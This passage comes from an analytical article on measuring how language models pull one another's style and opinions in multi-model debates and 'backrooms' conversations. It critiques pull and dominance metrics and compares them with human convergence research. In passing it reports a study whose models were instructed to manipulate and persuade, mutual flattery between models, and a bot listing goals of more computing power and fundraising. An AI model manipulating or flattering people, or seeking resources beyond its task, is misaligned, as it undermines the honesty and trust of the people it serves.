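Ko and Geiping did check how much off-axis drift ordinary variation would produce. They replaced A's mixed-play endpoint with one of its self-play endpoints from a different topic and calculated the drift again. It averaged 0.75, compared with 0.82 in the real mixed debates. Most of the drift is therefore within the normal spread of a model's endpoints. Changing the topic adds variation that two runs on the same topic wouldn't have, so the true excess over ordinary variation may be somewhat larger.

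### Correcting the pull score

The remedy is to stop using one run for two purposes. With two self-play runs of each model on every topic, a researcher can start A's movement from one run and draw the line to B from the other:

α_A = (m_A − s_A1) · (s_B1 − s_A2) / [(s_B1 − s_A2) · (s_B2 − s_A1)]

The two brackets in the numerator share no runs, so an unmoved model scores zero on average. The denominator multiplies two independent measurements of the line, so noise doesn't inflate the line's length. The denominator can be close to zero for a single topic, so it is best to average the numerator and the denominator over all topics before dividing. In the noisy example, this recovers the true pulls of 0.1 and 0.6.

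A self-play null for pull would serve as a second check. The researcher replaces m_A with the endpoint of another self-play run of A on the same topic and calculates the pull with the original formula. The average over many such runs is the score of an unmoved model, which can be subtracted from the measured pull. In the example the null is 0.375 for A and 0 for B, which leaves 0.06 and 0.38. Both are too small by the same factor, so the right model still has the higher score. The spread of the null scores also shows how large a pull must be to be unlikely to arise by chance.

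Neither correction costs much, because one set of self-play runs serves all of a model's pairings.

### A related problem in human speech

People in conversation tend to become more alike in pitch, speed and choice of words, which linguists call convergence. A common measure, difference-in-difference, takes the distance between two speakers before they talk and subtracts the distance afterwards. *Limitations of difference-in-difference for measuring convergence* (Sanker and Cohen Priva, 2019) showed that this measure goes wrong in two ways. A speaker whose first recording happens to be unusually fast will probably slow down next time, and since most partners are closer to average, this looks like convergence. A speaker who starts very close to the partner has almost no room to converge, so ordinary variation looks like divergence.

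Starting distance appeared to predict convergence in 71 per cent of 10,000 simulated samples, each made up of 50 pairs who had no influence on each other. The same bias affected an experiment by Hauser, Graham and Zhang in which speakers imitated a voice with an altered "s" sound. An apparent difference in how much native and non-native speakers imitated the voice came from their starting distances.

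Sanker and Cohen Priva recommend a regression instead:

speech with partner = b₀ + b₁ × own baseline + b₂ × partner's baseline + error

Here b₁ measures a speaker's consistency and b₂ measures convergence. In the simulation, this method produced the false link with starting distance in only 2.5 per cent of samples, about as often as expected by chance. The same regression could predict a model's mixed-play endpoint from the two self-play endpoints across many pairings. If each model ended on the line between its own self-play endpoint and its partner's, b₂ would equal the pull and b₁ would equal 1 minus the pull.

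The choice of baseline also matters. In *Natural Leaders*, Cohen Priva and Sanker (2020) studied telephone conversations between strangers, who had a median of nine partners each. They took each person's baseline from that person's conversations with other partners. A partner's speech from the shared conversation would have been a poor baseline because an exciting topic can make both people talk faster, and the partner may be converging too.

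Self-play endpoints avoid both problems, but a model's own copy is an unusual partner. The amplifying model described earlier reaches a spiritual score of 10 only with another amplifier. A baseline from its conversations with several other models would be much lower, and comparing its conversations with B to that baseline would show what effect B has on it that other partners don't.

Cohen Priva and Sanker also estimated separately how readily a person converges and how much convergence that person brings out in others. Across six features of speech, they found that people differed consistently only in how much convergence they brought out. A dominance score combines the two tendencies, and the linear model gives each language model only a weight for yielding. If language models resemble people here, predicting a new pairing would also require a number for how strongly each model draws its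 partners toward it.

Human research also offers a way to check whether speakers sound alike because of a common tendency. *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2024) examined 66 dialogues about unfamiliar objects and compared the real pairs with pseudo-pairs of speakers who had never talked to each other. Real pairs shared more phrases, so the objects alone couldn't account for the similarity. For language models, a researcher could compare A's messages to B with the messages that B wrote to C at the same turn. If those are as similar as the messages A and B exchanged, A and B would have sounded alike without talking to each other.

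### Who follows whom from turn to turn

Endpoints don't show the order of events, which can suggest who led. For dialogues between students and a robot, *Comparison of Lexical Alignment with a Teachable Robot* (2022) counts which speaker was first to use each expression that both eventually used. If A introduced 30 of 40 shared expressions, its share is 0.75, and an even split would be 0.5. Being first doesn't prove influence, because B might have used the expression later anyway, and the model that opens the conversation has a head start.

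Other measures compare each reply with the message it answers. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) measured how much people echo each other's function words, such as articles and prepositions. In more than 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 in the US Supreme Court, people with less power generally echoed more. Some people may echo everyone, so the researchers also followed editors who became administrators to see whether the same person's echoing changed with status. The equivalent for a language model is to compare its echoing across several partners.

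Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models take over one speaker's lines in existing human dialogues while the other speaker's lines stayed as written, so any adjustment must come from the model. Baselines are needed because any sensible reply shares a topic with the message before it. The study compared the models' replies with a random line from the same collection and with the original human reply. The models often matched the previous message more closely than the human had, in length and in reused words. This design can't show how the partner would have adjusted in return.

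When both partners are free to respond, a researcher can compare how well each one's turns predict the other's. Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, scored the emotional tone of each turn in 87 stories that a person and a language model wrote in alternating turns. The slope was 0.23 when they predicted the model's next turn from the person's, and 0.09 when they predicted the person's next turn from the model's, which suggests that the models followed the people more than the reverse.

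Fundal and Bizzoni also measured whether new ideas lasted. Novelty is how unpredictable a turn is, given the story so far. Transience is how unpredictable the partner's next turn is, given the current one, and resonance is novelty minus transience. The slope of resonance on novelty was 0.94 for people and 0.84 for models, but the subtraction guarantees most of this. The slope would be 1 even if novelty had no effect on the next turn. The informative part is the gap below 1, which is 0.06 for people and 0.16 for models. They acknowledge the algebraic link and report both versions.

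Because the models strictly alternate, these comparisons can't use timing, such as the pauses and interruptions that help show who is leading in ordinary speech. Every message comes one turn after the partner's, so only the strength of the two links can differ. A shared trend can also create a link where there is no influence. For example, two models might grow more effusive at the same rate whoever they talk to, with A scoring 1, 3, 5 and 7 and B scoring 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the turns between. Each message would then predict the next one perfectly in both directions. The researcher has to subtract the trend that each model shows in self-play, or at least include the model's own previous message in the regression.

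Only chance variation remains. If A happens to use more emoji than usual in one message and B's next message also has more than usual, that is some evidence of influence, and many such cases can add up to a reliable estimate. Once the two models settle into nearly identical messages, there is too little variation left to provide this evidence. Turn-by-turn measures therefore depend on the conversation before that point, while endpoint measures need the part after it.

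## Which models moved in the largest controlled experiment?

In the debates that Ko and Geiping ran, Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners and drew them furthest towards itself, while GPT-4.1 nano moved most. The paper describes Haiku as a strong attractor and GPT-4.1 nano as especially malleable. The evidence about Haiku is much stronger, because GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner.

### Who debated whom

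Seven models took part in the mixed debates: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Google's Gemini Flash Lite (Gemini Flash below), xAI's Grok 4.1, Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Six of them debated each other in every combination, while GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini. Claude Opus, a larger Anthropic model than Haiku, appears in the self-play results but took part in no mixed debates.

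Both debaters received a system prompt that placed them in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and asked for well-reasoned opinions. The prompt also told each debater that it "intrinsically" believed the case for its side. On free college, for example, it gave the supporter the belief that free college would reduce student debt, and the opposer the belief that it would cost taxpayers billions. Each 20-turn debate began with a neutral message that mentioned both sides and asked for the model's thoughts.

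Ko and Geiping also ran self-play with two "discussants" that had no side to defend. They tested discussants and repeated runs only in self-play, not in mixed debates, so we don't know whether Haiku would still lead if the models had no sides to defend, or how much a second run of the same mixed debate would differ from the first.

### Does each model have an endpoint of its own?

A pull score is hard to interpret unless the two models end up in different places in self-play. To show that they do, Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between a model's self-play endpoints and those of the nearest other model, and divide it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat any ratio above 1 as separation, and the ratios range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

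However, this ratio can never be below 1. The average squared distance between the two models' endpoints equals the model's own spread plus the average squared distance from the rival's endpoints to the model's centre. Dividing by the spread therefore gives 1 plus a second ratio, which the paper's tables also list. This second ratio is 3.08 for Gemini Flash but only 0.50 for Nemotron, 0.55 for Grok, 0.81 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.84 for Claude Opus. A value below 1 means that the rival's endpoints are, on average, closer to the centre of the model's region than the model's own endpoints are. The rival in all four of these cases is Gemini Flash, whose compact region seems to overlap with the four broader ones.

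Other evidence does suggest that endpoints depend on the model. Ko and Geiping calculated silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The score was 0.07 when they grouped the endpoints by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. Both are close to zero, but a test with shuffled labels indicates that neither is due to chance.

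Lopez-Sola and colleagues used the same embedding method on 35 self-play conversations with no set topic. The endpoints clustered by model, with some overlap. Model identity accounted for 43 per cent of the differences between messages on the second of the two main axes of variation, and for 72 per cent from turn 20 onwards.

The pull formula requires clearly separate endpoints on each topic, which two broad regions can contain even if they overlap. But chance can also have a larger effect when the regions are broad.

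### How far each model moved

The table gives each model's average pull, which is how far it moved along the line to its partner's self-play endpoint, as a fraction of the line's length. The spread is the mean squared distance of a model's self-play endpoints from their average. The last column gives the model's off-axis drift minus the amount Ko and Geiping would expect from ordinary variation between topics.

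| Model | Partners | Mean pull (95% interval) | Self-play spread | Excess off-axis drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 | 0.665 (0.586 to 0.742) | 0.384 | −0.162 |
| Nemotron | 5 | 0.588 (0.554 to 0.623) | 0.375 | 0.005 |
| Gemini Flash | 5 | 0.540 (0.491 to 0.586) | 0.072 | 0.190 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 0.517 (0.484 to 0.551) | 0.312 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0.442 (0.402 to 0.483) | 0.143 | 0.123 |
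| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 0.357 (0.326 to 0.388) | 0.138 | 0.106 |
| Claude Haiku | 5 | 0.266 (0.235 to 0.298) | 0.300 | −0.014 |

Haiku moved about a quarter of the distance and GPT-4.1 nano two-thirds. GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, which came from the same developer, so its interval doesn't account for the choice of partner. It might have moved less with Grok or Haiku, and a fair comparison with the other models would need its five missing pairings. GPT-4o mini's dominance score was 0.364, so it must have moved about 0.30 of the distance itself (0.665 − 0.364). Together the two models covered 97 per cent of the line between them, so they almost met along it.

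The paper's conclusion uses GPT-4o mini as its example of a malleable model, but the table doesn't support that choice because four of the other six models moved further.

Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen moved off the line by more than their normal spread would produce. Their self-play endpoints are also the most compact, so they may have picked up some of their partners' variability.

According to the conference abstract, mixed endpoints usually fall between the two self-play regions. Measured along the line between those regions, 98 to 100 per cent of each model's endpoints do, though most also lie well to one side of the line. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because run-to-run noise alone can put endpoints between the regions.

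### Who led in each pair

Ko and Geiping report 17 results for dominance, the difference between the two models' pulls. Their table sometimes lists the model with the weaker pull first, which makes the score negative, but here the model with the stronger pull always comes first. The intervals come from resampling the topics within each pair 2,000 times.

| Leader | Partner | Dominance (95% interval) | Contraction, % (95% interval) |
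|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | Nemotron | 0.538 (0.432 to 0.639) | 4.0 (−5.5 to 16.8) |
| Claude Haiku | GPT-4o mini | 0.507 (0.451 to 0.570) | 32.2 (26.4 to 37.9) |
| Claude Haiku | Gemini Flash | 0.484 (0.365 to 0.603) | 36.6 (29.4 to 42.7) |
| Qwen 3.5 | Gemini Flash | 0.396 (0.260 to 0.522) | 17.2 (7.3 to 25.8) |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.364 (0.209 to 0.514) | 68.0 (63.5 to 72.2) |
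| Gemini Flash | Grok 4.1 | 0.332 (0.215 to 0.437) | −1.3 (−11.9 to 9.0) |
| Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron | 0.280 (0.205 to 0.352) | 37.3 (31.3 to 41.9) |
| Qwen 3.5 | Grok 4.1 (Qwen listed first) | 0.264 (0.132 to 0.400) | 11.7 (5.2 to 17.9) |
| Claude Haiku | Grok 4.1 | 0.263 (0.139 to 0.399) | 2.3 (−5.9 to 10.9) |
| GPT-4o mini | Nemotron | 0.251 (0.115 to 0.382) | 13.8 (6.3 to 21.4) |
| GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | 0.245 (0.064 to 0.431) | 52.7 (45.6 to 58.4) |
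| Qwen 3.5 | Grok 4.1 (Grok listed first) | 0.227 (0.097 to 0.346) | 9.0 (2.4 to 15.7) |
| Qwen 3.5 | GPT-4o mini | 0.206 (0.102 to 0.322) | 29.7 (25.3 to 34.1) |
| Gemini Flash | Nemotron | 0.157 (−0.015 to 0.322) | 39.6 (26.8 to 52.6) |
| GPT-4o mini | Grok 4.1 | 0.083 (−0.035 to 0.209) | 10.1 (−4.0 to 20.7) |
| Claude Haiku | Qwen 3.5 | 0.042 (−0.089 to 0.180) | 26.9 (22.2 to 31.6) |
| Grok 4.1 | Nemotron | 0.035 (−0.041 to 0.114) | 11.1 (4.5 to 18.0) |

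Haiku scores higher than its partner in all five of its pairings, but the difference with Qwen is tiny and its interval includes zero, so those two are better described as level. Ko and Geiping nevertheless conclude that Haiku dominates all five partners.

The 17 results cover 16 different pairs because Grok and Qwen appear twice, once in each order. Ko and Geiping define contraction for unordered pairs, so the order should not affect the measure. The two rows are probably separate sets of debates, perhaps with the first speaker or the sides swapped. Qwen leads in both, by 0.227 and 0.264. These rows are the closest the results come to a repeated mixed experiment, and their agreement is reassuring.

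### Dominance without convergence

Contraction averages 23.6 per cent, so most pairs ended somewhat closer together than their self-play endpoints were. The amount of contraction is almost unrelated to dominance, with a correlation of 0.09 across the 17 rows.

Haiku dominates Nemotron by 0.538, the largest difference in the table, yet the two finished only 4 per cent closer. Nemotron moved towards Haiku in the ways that distinguish their self-play conversations, but the two came to differ in other ways. As a rough calculation, if Nemotron's pull was 0.538 higher than Haiku's and both were between 0 and 1, the gap remaining along the line was at most 0.46 of its original length. For the total distance to be 0.96 of the original, the models must have ended at least 0.84 of that original distance apart in other directions.

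Some of this new distance is probably chance, since both models' endpoints vary a lot. Even so, an operator shouldn't expect Nemotron to write like Haiku just because Haiku dominates it. Gemini Flash leads Grok by 0.332, but the two didn't become more alike. Measured with the second embedding model, they ended 13 per cent further apart (interval 1 to 26 per cent).

The pairing of GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash had the second-highest contraction, at 52.7 per cent, but a fairly modest dominance score of 0.245.

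### What the partners picked up

The trait scores show more clearly what changed in the writing. The table shows how much, on average, each model changed its partners' scores from their self-play scores. Agreement runs from −1 to 1 and the other traits from 0 to 1. Meta-commentary is the share of a message's argumentative content that is about the conversation itself.

| Influencing model | Meta-commentary | Flattery | Assertiveness | Agreement |
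|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | +0.151 | −0.040 | −0.118 | −0.076 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +0.003 | +0.097 | +0.056 | −0.109 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.002 | +0.080 | +0.007 | +0.060 |
| Gemini Flash | +0.021 | +0.116 | −0.012 | +0.039 |
| Grok 4.1 | +0.025 | −0.041 | +0.111 | −0.278 |
| Nemotron | +0.035 | −0.020 | +0.244 | +0.167 |

Haiku's effect on its partners' meta-commentary is more than four times that of any other model. Meta-commentary is also Haiku's most distinctive habit, averaging 0.331 in self-play compared with 0.116 for Qwen. Haiku's partners conceded more points (+0.098) and used much less of their messages to build on earlier claims (−0.228). The effect on meta-commentary grew during the debates. From the first three turns to the last three, the partners' meta-commentary rose by 0.161 more than it did in self-play.

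A debate about banning mobile phones in schools shows the change. Haiku pointed out to Gemini Flash that they had stopped arguing and started solving problems together, and asked whether they had really tested their consensus. Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to examine the conversation too. Haiku later described a pattern in which Gemini would state a position, Haiku would complicate it, and Gemini would absorb the complication at a more abstract level. Gemini accepted this description.

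Partners also adopted Haiku's way of referring to itself as an AI. Haiku's messages were less similar in meaning from turn to turn than in self-play. Ko and Geiping suggest that Haiku shaped the form of the conversation without determining its content.

Other models led on other traits. For example, Qwen influenced how appreciative Gemini Flash was. Nemotron had the lower score in all five of its pairings, yet it raised its partners' assertiveness more than any other model did. A model that moves toward its partner in overall meaning and style can evidently still pass on a strong habit.

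One of the paper's examples seems to be mislabelled. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash ended up thanking and praising each other, with hardly any argument left. Ko and Geiping present this as flattery that Gemini induced. But a debate about medical marijuana between two copies of GPT-4o mini ended in much the same mutual praise, and the average flattery scores of GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash are almost identical, at 0.516 and 0.518. A tendency the two models share explains the exchange at least as well, and GPT-4o mini leads this pair in the embeddings.

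### Opinions moved differently

In self-play without assigned sides, Grok settled at a higher level of support for the proposals than Haiku did. Haiku stayed below 3, the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale.

In the mixed debates, Gemini, the GPT models and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they were on. Some GPT opposers ended more supportive than they began. Grok stayed strongly supportive, although it moved more than half the distance to its partners' endpoints in embedding space.

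As a partial check on these self-reported ratings, Ko and Geiping asked the model how correct each statement was instead of whether it agreed, and the results were very similar. This doesn't rule out role-playing, because the role instruction was still in the model's history both times.

### Do the results form a ranking?

For the six models that were all paired with each other, the consistent ranking mentioned earlier is Haiku, Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash, Grok, and Nemotron. Ko and Geiping don't combine their results into one order themselves.

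The ranking is less certain than the 2 per cent probability of getting a consistent order by chance suggests, because four of the 15 pairs have intervals that include zero. If we count only the 11 clear results, chance would produce a consistent order about 16 per cent of the time. Those 11 results place Haiku and Qwen above the other four models, but don't show which of the two ranks higher. GPT-4o mini comes third, Gemini Flash ranks above Grok, and Nemotron could be anywhere below GPT-4o mini.

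Averaging over topics first reversed dominance in 7 of the 17 rows, and the intervals don't account for this either. Only four rows have unclear intervals, so at least three of the reversals were in rows that look statistically secure.

Another table in the paper shows how strongly each model drew its partners towards its own self-play endpoint. Haiku is first again with 0.63, and Qwen is second with 0.48. Below them the order changes, with Grok (0.38) and Nemotron (0.37) above GPT-4o mini (0.34). Gemini Flash is last with 0.15. A model that draws others strongly can still have a low dominance score if it is also easily drawn itself, which may explain part of the difference.

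Errors at the company serving Qwen may also have affected its high ranking. They prevented Ko and Geiping from describing the late stage of a Qwen self-play debate. If similar errors cut short many of Qwen's debates, some of its endpoints would be messages sent before the conversation had settled.

### How much could noise explain?

The bias described earlier makes a model with variable endpoints look easy to move, and it can produce a consistent ranking by itself. Ordered from least to most variable endpoints, the six models are Gemini Flash, Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Haiku, Grok and Nemotron. This matches the dominance ranking, except that Haiku and Gemini Flash are swapped. The absence of cycles is therefore weak evidence that each model has a fixed strength. The positions of Haiku and Gemini Flash are more informative, because endpoint variability alone would have put them the other way round.

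The paper doesn't estimate the bias, but an upper limit can be calculated from its published spreads. If all of the spread is variation between runs, the bias in a dominance score is the difference between the two models' spreads divided by the mean squared distance between their endpoints. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the difference is 0.384 − 0.143, or 0.241. The mean squared distance between these two isn't published, but it must be at least 0.696, which is GPT-4.1 nano's mean squared distance from its nearest rival. The bias is therefore at most 0.241 / 0.696, or 0.35, almost all of the measured 0.364.

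The same calculation for all 16 pairs gives four groups:

| Possible effect of noise | Pairs, with the leader first |
|---|---|
| Works against the leader | Haiku over GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Qwen; Qwen over Gemini Flash; GPT-4o mini over Gemini Flash |
| Explains a small part of the lead | Haiku over Nemotron (0.11 of 0.538) and Grok (0.02 of 0.263); Qwen over GPT-4o mini (0.02 of 0.206) |
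| Explains nearly all of it | GPT-4o mini over GPT-4.1 nano (0.35 of 0.364) |
| Could explain all of it | Qwen, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash over Grok and Nemotron; Grok over Nemotron |

These limits assume that noise makes up the same share of every model's spread, which may not be true. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran each model several times with the same prompt and opening, so differences between topics could not add to the spread. Most models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, followed similar paths each time, but GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 followed a different path in every conversation. If Haiku's spread in the debates came mostly from the topics and Grok's mostly from chance, noise could explain Haiku's lead over Grok as well. It could also explain all of GPT-4o mini's lead over GPT-4.1 nano.

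Haiku's leads over Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are larger than the bias noise could cause, even if all of the partner's spread is noise and none of Haiku's is. In that worst case, the bias would be at most 0.18 for Gemini Flash and 0.36 for GPT-4o mini, while the measured leads are 0.484 and 0.507. These are the most secure results in the experiment. Gemini Flash's mobility is also hard to attribute to noise. Its endpoints are by far the most compact, so noise should make it look firm, but it still covered 0.54 of the distance to its partners.

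### What the debates leave untested

Most of the seven models are small and cheap, and Claude Opus was never paired with a different model. Its self-play endpoints were the most spread out, at 0.574, so Haiku's results are a poor guide to how a larger Claude would behave.

The debaters also had a topic and, in the mixed debates, a side to argue. Models told to disagree have a reason to keep their positions that models with complete freedom lack. Meta-commentary might also spread more easily in a debate, because models that have run out of arguments may start commenting on the debate itself. To find out whether Haiku leads in open conversation, someone would have to repeat the pairings without roles or topics.

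No full replication has appeared yet, and the closest later experiment measured only opinions. *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) ran 480 debates between OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about the cause of climate change. In each debate, a "discussant" with no assigned view faced an "opponent" that argued for human causes, for natural causes or for neither. In half of the debates, the opponent was also told to manipulate and persuade. Each model rated its position before and after 20 rounds, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes).

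| Discussant | Opponent | Discussant's shift | Opponent's shift | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | −0.11 | +1.23 | −1.26 |
| Gemini | Gemini | −0.63 | +0.07 | −0.25 |
| Luna | Gemini | +0.03 | −0.79 | +0.83 |
| Gemini | Luna | −0.93 | +1.16 | +0.70 |

Copies of Luna converged clearly. Copies of Gemini converged less, and their interval includes zero. The gap widened in both mixed pairings, and those intervals exclude zero.

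Luna's shift was almost the same whether it debated another Luna or Gemini, differing by 0.14 as discussant and 0.07 as opponent. Gemini's shift changed more when it debated Luna instead of another Gemini, by 0.30 as discussant and 0.86 as opponent, both times towards natural causes. But Luna discussants started at 5.91, almost the top of the scale, so the Gemini opponents were moving away from their partner. A score based only on which model moved less would not show that Luna, the firmer model, failed to win Gemini over.

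Siahkamari and colleagues compare opinions before and after the conversation, while Ko and Geiping compare endpoints in meaning and style with those from self-play, so the widening gap doesn't contradict Ko and Geiping's contraction. The models marked about nine in ten of their partner's arguments as accepted, which suggests they could agree from message to message while their overall ratings moved apart. The experiment can't show how common this is because it used only one topic and two models. The instruction to manipulate had no consistent effect.

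*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) found a different asymmetry in simulated social networks where two to four models ran the accounts. The researchers rotated the models among the same personas so that a popular character couldn't give one model an advantage. In the two- and three-model networks, accounts run by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments, and the model drew the most comments in 94 per cent of the runs that included it. Mistral's Magistral Small received fewer comments than expected from every other model. The choice of model explained 10 per cent of the variation in comments per post in two-model networks and 32 per cent in four-model networks.

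Roytburg and Ippolito call gpt-oss-20b an attractor, meaning that other accounts reply to it. They didn't measure whether those accounts began to write like it. But their result suggests that a model's effect on others can depend on how many different models are present, which debates between two models can't show.

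## What do the public "backrooms" conversations show?

People were posting conversations between language models online well before anyone measured where such conversations end up. The best-known collection is Infinite Backrooms, which the artist and AI researcher Andy Ayrey started in March 2024. Ayrey linked two instances of Claude 3 Opus in a simulated command line, a text-only screen for typing instructions to a computer. Both sides were the same model, so these conversations can't show whether one model leads another.

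Later scripts made mixed-play possible. In *Multi-Model Infinite Backrooms*, the programmer robbie-wasabi adapted Ayrey's program so that OpenAI's GPT models can talk to Claude models in the same simulated command line. A separate replication adds OpenAI's o1 models and runs conversations indefinitely by default. It allows Claude and GPT-4 models 1,024 tokens per reply, but allows o1 8,192. Although o1 uses some of those tokens for hidden reasoning, it can still write much longer messages than its partner. If the partner repeated more of o1's words than o1 repeated of the partner's, that might only be because o1 wrote more.

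### What the prompt supplies

In Ayrey's version, one instance plays the machine and the other explores it by typing commands. The machine's prompt makes capital letters, punctuation and even meaning optional. The prompts therefore give the instances a shared setting, a loose style and different roles before either writes anything.

The shared setting can make two models seem to influence each other. If a GPT model and a Claude model both write in lower case about hidden files, each may just be following the prompt. The roles can also make one model seem dominant, because the model that plays the machine invents most of what the explorer finds. Suppose that model A's true lead over model B is 0.1 on the dominance score, and that playing the machine adds 0.3 to a model's lead. A scores 0.4 when it plays the machine and −0.2 when B does. A researcher who runs the pair only once could name either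 model as the leader, depending on the roles, but averaging the two runs gives the correct 0.1.

Models also differ in how readily they join in the simulation. In a logged self-play run from October 2024, GPT-4o responded to the simulated terminal with a polite greeting and an offer to carry out commands. A model that joins in immediately will probably seem to lead a more hesitant partner, though the hesitant model might do better with a different prompt.

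An example posted under the MATS catalogue suggests that instructions can matter a lot. A reader tried the catalogue's set-up with two copies of GPT-4o, which kept extending a dull plan for consulting teachers and parents about AI in schools. The same reader posted a conversation between GPT-4o and "Fi", a mystical persona also running on GPT-4o. The plain instance had no persona description and couldn't see Fi's, yet it wrote about sanctuary, stillness and having come home, and copied Fi's unusual brackets.

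The plain instance had clearly moved a long way from the school plans. Since both sides ran on the same model, the difference must have come from Fi's instructions and history, or from how the conversation opened. The reader doesn't say whether the two conversations opened the same way. We would also need a conversation between two copies of Fi to know whether Fi had moved.

An opening message can also determine what the models discuss. In October 2024 the Daily Dot quoted an Infinite Backrooms conversation with Truth Terminal, a bot Ayrey created to post on X. The bot introduced itself, listed goals that included more computing power and a token launch to raise $5 million, and asked what it should do next. If its partner then discusses fundraising, it is answering the bot's question, which is weak evidence that it would follow the bot's lead on other topics. The Daily Dot also noted doubts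 about how autonomous the bot was, since Ayrey held the log-ins for its account.

### Which conversations people post

People tend to post the conversations they find striking, and this can make one model look dominant when it isn't. Suppose models A and B talk 100 times and each leads 50 of the conversations. The ones A leads end in invented rituals, and the ones B leads end in checklists. If people post one in five of the ritual conversations and one in fifty of the checklist conversations, the public will see ten conversations led by A and one led by B.

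A posted conversation can still show that something is possible. One authentic transcript is enough to refute a claim that two different models never reach a mystical state together, or that Grok never abandons its word play. It can also suggest which features to count in an experiment. But a researcher needs all the runs, including the uninteresting ones, to estimate how often a model leads.

### The synchroil conversation

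In the most fully described mixed conversation in the MATS catalogue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a colour called synchroil. In the published excerpts, Sonnet proposed the exercise by asking Grok to describe a colour it had never seen, and suggested a hue that vibrates with mutual recognition. Grok then made up the name from "sync" and "roil" and gave the colour a texture of interference fringes.

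Sonnet had apparently already adopted one of Grok's coinages, because it began the same message by repeating "wave-mate" and saying that it loved the word. Later, Sonnet wrote a rite with headings in capitals and called the covenant an "attentional virus", and Grok confirmed in capitals that the virus was loose. Sonnet's vocabulary here is closer to Grok's usual wordplay than to the reflective prose that Sonnet 4.5 writes when talking to a copy of itself, so Sonnet seems to have moved further than Grok in vocabulary.

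Sonnet was also the one to object, warning that the two models were iterating on their own outputs and suggesting that it might be best to stop. The catalogue's author comments that Grok "doesn't care", but Grok accepted the warning in its reply and chose truth over the myth they had built, though in the same ornate language. The messages then shrank to a wave emoji between two black squares.

Both the objection and the ending resemble Sonnet 4.5's self-play. In the run Kaj Sotala published in *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?*, the two instances that broke off to write a story later agreed to rest and ended by exchanging single dots. Grok's self-play is usually much noisier, so Grok may have moved further from its usual tone and length than Sonnet did.

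The ending could equally well come from a tendency the models share, since several others in the catalogue finish with symbols, dots or empty brackets when they talk to their own copies. A researcher would have to count how many of Grok's self-play conversations also end in near-silence to choose between the explanations.

The last few messages contain very little evidence about which model led, because the two were copying each other exactly. The repeated message changed only once in the excerpt, when Sonnet added "Synchroil rests" between the squares and Grok copied it.

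### Do mixed pairs repeat themselves less?

The catalogue's released data include six mixed pairs. A reader compressed each data file with Brotli, a general-purpose compression program, and divided the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive text has a higher ratio.

| Files | Compression ratio |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast with GPT-5.2 | 3.17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.32 |
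| Claude Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3 Flash | 3.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.2 | 3.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Kimi K2.5 | 3.83 |
| 51 self-play files | 9.3 to 57.3 |
| One further self-play file (Llama 3.3 8B) | 1.17 |

The compression figures may not show that different models repeat themselves far less than copies do. The reader didn't claim this, and used the figures only to pick out the most repetitive models. The gap between mixed and self-play files is suspiciously clean, with no file between 4 and 9. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 11.7 in self-play, although the catalogue describes it as less prone to getting stuck than other models. English prose commonly shrinks to about a third of its size, so the mixed files look like ordinary text. The self-play files must contain something that compresses unusually well even when the conversation is varied.

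Duplicate copies of the messages could explain the high compression. The program that runs a conversation keeps each reply in two histories, and it may save both along with the transcript. Brotli can store a second or third copy of the same text in almost no extra space. If a conversation shrinks 3.5-fold when the file holds it once, a file that holds it three times will shrink about 10.5-fold, which is typical of the self-play files from the large commercial models. The number of conversations in a file also affects the compression, because conversations with similar openings will share some text.

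The figures vary a lot even among self-play files. Four files labeled with the same early training stage of an OLMo model score 17, 24, 43 and 54. The Llama 3.3 8B file hardly compresses, probably because it is nearly empty.

A fair comparison would use only the text of the messages, cut every conversation to the same number of turns and compress each one separately. It would still miss the kind of loop that ended the synchroil conversation. If 20 messages of 2,000 characters are followed by a loop of ten five-character messages, the loop is a third of the messages but only about 0.1 per cent of the text.

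The six mixed files are probably more comparable with each other. The three that include Grok have the lowest ratios, perhaps because invented words are hard to compress. But this would happen by chance one time in 20, and nobody predicted the pattern before seeing the figures.

A more promising use of the mixed data is to compare Sonnet 4.5, Grok and GPT-5.2. Each talked to both of the others, and all three have self-play files, so a researcher could calculate every pull among them and check whether GPT-5.2 still writes checklists when it talks to Grok. The three results would only weakly test whether the models form a ranking, because chance alone would produce a consistent order three times out of four.

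### Claude and Kimi

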